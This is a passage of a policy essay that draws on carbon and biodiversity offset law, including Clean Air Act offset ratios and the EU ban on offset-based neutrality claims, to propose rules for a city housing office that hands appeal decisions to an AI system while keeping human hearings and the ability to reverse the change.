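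The extra reductions help a polluted area move towards the standard, so the worst areas have the highest ratios. They also leave a little room for error, but even the Extreme ratio fails if less than two-thirds of each reduction is real. That margin may be enough for a neighbouring factory whose emissions a regulator can measure. But an offset with a q of 0.19, the figure from the hearings example, would need a ratio of more than five to one to break even.

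The duty also doesn't cover small sources. It generally begins at 100 tons a year in Marginal areas and 10 in Extreme ones, and many sources below the threshold can together emit a great deal of pollution. In Serious areas the Act partly deals with this by adding together a plant's increases over five years, so that the owner can't avoid the duty by expanding in small steps.

The Act also makes an exception for rocket testing. If a federal agency finds that the tests are essential to national security, and the operator has used every available offset but still needs more, the state may charge a fee instead. The fee can't exceed one and a half times the average cost of recent pollution controls in the area, and the state must spend it on reducing emissions there as much as possible. This lets an important activity continue when offsets run out, but because the fee is capped, the operator may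 pay less than it costs to undo the harm.

### What a company may say

European Union Directive 2024/825 prohibits companies from telling consumers that a product has a neutral, reduced or positive effect on greenhouse gas emissions if the claim depends on offsetting. Segal (2026) reports in *New EU Anti-Greenwashing Rules Enter into Force* that the directive took effect for companies on 27 September 2026. According to the database Climate Change Laws of the World (2024), the prohibition applies in all cases, so a regulator doesn't have to show that a particular claim misled anyone.

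Some German energy companies, for instance, sell gas tariffs that combine renewable gas certificates with carbon credits, according to the carbon market firm Abatable. A company can no longer use the credits to justify calling such a tariff "climate neutral", even if it fully explains how they work. It can still make the claim if the claim is true of the product's own emissions from production to disposal, as the legal news site JD Supra explains.

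The company may also tell customers that it pays for the projects behind the credits. CSR Tools' *The EmpCo Directive and the New EU FAQ* (2026), a guide from a consultancy, gives "We finance a reforestation project in Kenya" as an acceptable example, as long as the company keeps this apart from its claims about the product. This is a contribution claim, in which the company reports a payment without saying that it cancels anything. If the trees die, the company has paid for a project that failed, but it hasn't told customers that their heating did no harm.

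The prohibition covers marketing to consumers but generally not companies' formal sustainability reports. It treats excellent and worthless offsets alike, so a company gets no advertising advantage from choosing better ones. It also doesn't make anyone emit less. Gros (2026) points out in *Brussels has a one-legged plan to fight greenwashing* that companies still have no clear way to prove that an environmental claim is true.

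A second law, the Green Claims Directive, was supposed to help with that, but the EU effectively paused it in 2025. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Green claims directive*, the version that national governments agreed on would have required a company making an offset claim to prove that it had a net-zero target, show progress towards it and state the percentage of its emissions it had offset.

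Contribution claims can also mislead, because a contribution can be any size. A company could emit a million tonnes, plant ten trees and truthfully advertise the trees. Readers may assume the planting makes up for the emissions unless the company gives both figures together.

### Taking offsets out of carbon markets

In *Carbon credits are failing to help with climate change* (*Nature*, 2025), Macintosh, Trencher and colleagues propose a more drastic rule. They want governments to phase offsets out of national carbon pricing schemes, which make companies pay for their emissions. About 40% of these schemes accept offsets, according to *How offsets are hampering decarbonisation and undermining carbon markets* (2025), a summary by the Potsdam Institute, one author's institute. The EU's own scheme stopped accepting them in 2020.

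Their argument is partly about prices. A company that can either cut a tonne of emissions or buy a credit won't pay much more for the cut than the credit costs. If the credit represents a reduction that never happened, it can be very cheap, and it pulls down the price of carbon for everyone in the scheme. Projects that make real reductions then struggle to compete because their credits cost more to produce.

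Many governments accept offsets to limit the cost of compliance. Macintosh and colleagues would use price caps for this instead. A company that couldn't meet its obligations would pay the government rather than a private seller of credits, and the terms would become stricter over time. They would keep credits only for methods that remove carbon for hundreds or thousands of years, and only for emissions that are hard to avoid. They would allow even these credits only once carbon prices fit the Paris Agreement's targets and the permitted level of emissions is close to zero. Oxford Smith School's *Carbon offsets have failed for 25 years* (2025) reports that Romm and colleagues, based on their review, also called for an end to most credits other than those for permanent removal.

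Maron and colleagues reach a different conclusion about biodiversity. They think even good projects, such as renewable energy, cause some unavoidable damage, and that abolishing offsets would shift the cost of repairing it from developers to the public. A tax on damage wouldn't necessarily help, because developers could pay it and destroy something irreplaceable, while the government spent the money on something easy to replace.

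Both positions can be right, depending on whether the harm can be avoided. A company that loses its carbon credits can often cut its own emissions instead, and the carbon price gives it a financial reason to do so, but a wind farm cannot be built without taking up land. For delegation, much depends on whether a city could get most of the benefits of AI while people still made the decisions.

### The same rules for the housing office

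The following version applies these rules to the housing office. The people who wrote them did not design them for AI systems and have not proposed this application.

1. *Keep the human decision if possible.* The office must first try designs in which an officer still decides, or in which every claimant can easily get a human appeal.
2. *Restore what the same claimants have lost.* If some appeals go to the AI system, the office could pay advisers to find claimants who missed the letter or were too ill to ask for an officer, and arrange hearings for them.
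3. *Offset only what remains, at more than one for one.* The new hearings must be of the same kind, preferably in the same city, and in place before the delegation starts. They must last as long as it does.
4. *Refuse to offset losses that nobody can reverse.* The office may not dismiss the last officers who could take the work back, however many hearings it funds elsewhere.
5. *Report everything else as a contribution.* The office publishes the number of decisions it has taken away from people next to the amount it has spent, and doesn't call the result neutral.

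The avoid-first rule can change what the office does even when offsets are cheap. In the earlier example, the office saves a net £1 million a year if it automates every appeal and funds 10,000 claimed hearings elsewhere. If having the AI system prepare files while officers decide saves only £800,000, an office that is free to offset will remove the officers. Under the rule, it must keep them unless it can show that this design wouldn't work. Someone outside the office should judge that, because the office would gain £200,000 a year by rejecting the design as impractical.

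Requiring hearings of the same kind also prevents an office from automating its difficult appeals and funding simple ones instead. To replace 100 difficult hearings at a ratio of 1.2, the office would need 120 real difficult hearings. If half of the hearings the programme claims are real, it would have to buy 240. The ratio has to apply to real hearings, because 120 claimed hearings would restore only 60.

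No offset ratio can make up for the local loss, so restoring hearings to the same people comes earlier in the order. Paying another city not to automate would earn no credit toward the pooled loss if that city would have had to offset its own delegation. Maron and colleagues make the same point about habitat. Saving a forest produces no net gain if a developer who cleared it would have had to replace it.

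Irreversibility comes in degrees, so the fourth rule needs a practical test. The treatment of irreplaceable habitat suggests that the office should have to show that its staff could take the appeals back, for instance by switching the system off for a week. If it couldn't, the council would treat the delegation as irreversible and refuse it.

The council should also add up delegations across the city over several years, as the Clean Air Act does with a plant's emissions in Serious areas. Otherwise, an exemption for small delegations would allow the gradual loss of human control that Kulveit and colleagues worry about, because an office could automate 500 appeals at a time and never reach the threshold.

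Reporting a contribution may also reduce moral licensing, if the effect is stronger when other people are watching. Officials would have less to boast about if they had to announce the lost hearings along with the money. Nobody has tested this, and a generous contribution might still earn them credit with voters.

### If strict rules lead people to do nothing

These rules would make many delegations pointless. If a new hearing costs as much as the one it replaces, any ratio above one makes the offset cost more than the office saves on officers. The office would then delegate only for some other reason, such as a staff shortage. This may be the right result for a city that merely wants to save money, but if the rule is voluntary, the office can automate anyway and stop paying for offsets.

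Carbon Gap (2025), a group that promotes carbon removal, raised a related concern in a letter about the Green Claims Directive. Permanent removal gets little public funding, and voluntary credit sales are among the few ways to pay for it. Strict rules on claims could discourage buyers and so reduce funding for permanent removal, the kind of offset that Macintosh and colleagues want to keep.

How serious this is depends on how good the ordinary offsets are. Suppose ten offices each automate 10,000 appeals. Under loose rules, they all buy offsets with a q of 0.19, and together they lose 81,000 human decisions. Under strict rules, some offices comply, either by restoring everything or by keeping their officers, and the rest offset nothing:

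| Offices that comply with strict rules | Human decisions lost by all ten |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90,000 |
| 2 | 80,000 |
| 5 | 50,000 |

Strict rules do better as soon as two of the ten comply. More generally, they protect more human decisions whenever the share of offices that comply is greater than q. If ordinary offsets had a q of 0.9, more than nine in ten offices would have to comply, and the objection would be a strong one. When most offsets are worthless, there is little to lose by discouraging them. (The sum covers only the pooled loss, and assumes that loose rules don't tempt any extra offices to automate.)

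A council can also make the rules compulsory. Under the Clean Air Act, for example, a refinery can't get the permit it needs to open without an offset. But a compulsory rule may cover only some of the harm. Maron and colleagues report that most damage to biodiversity goes ahead without any duty to offset it, even in places that have offset policies.

Refusing to delegate can also harm claimants. If the city can't recruit officers and people facing eviction wait a year for a decision, the delay may harm them more than an AI system would. The council could allow a temporary exception, like the one for rocket testing, once the office shows that it has tried to hire officers and has used every suitable offset. The council should charge at least what restoring the hearings would cost, without the Clean Air Act's upper limit, or the exception might become the cheapest way to automate. The exception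 should also keep the human appeal, with the most urgent cases heard first, since even a few officers could hear some of them.
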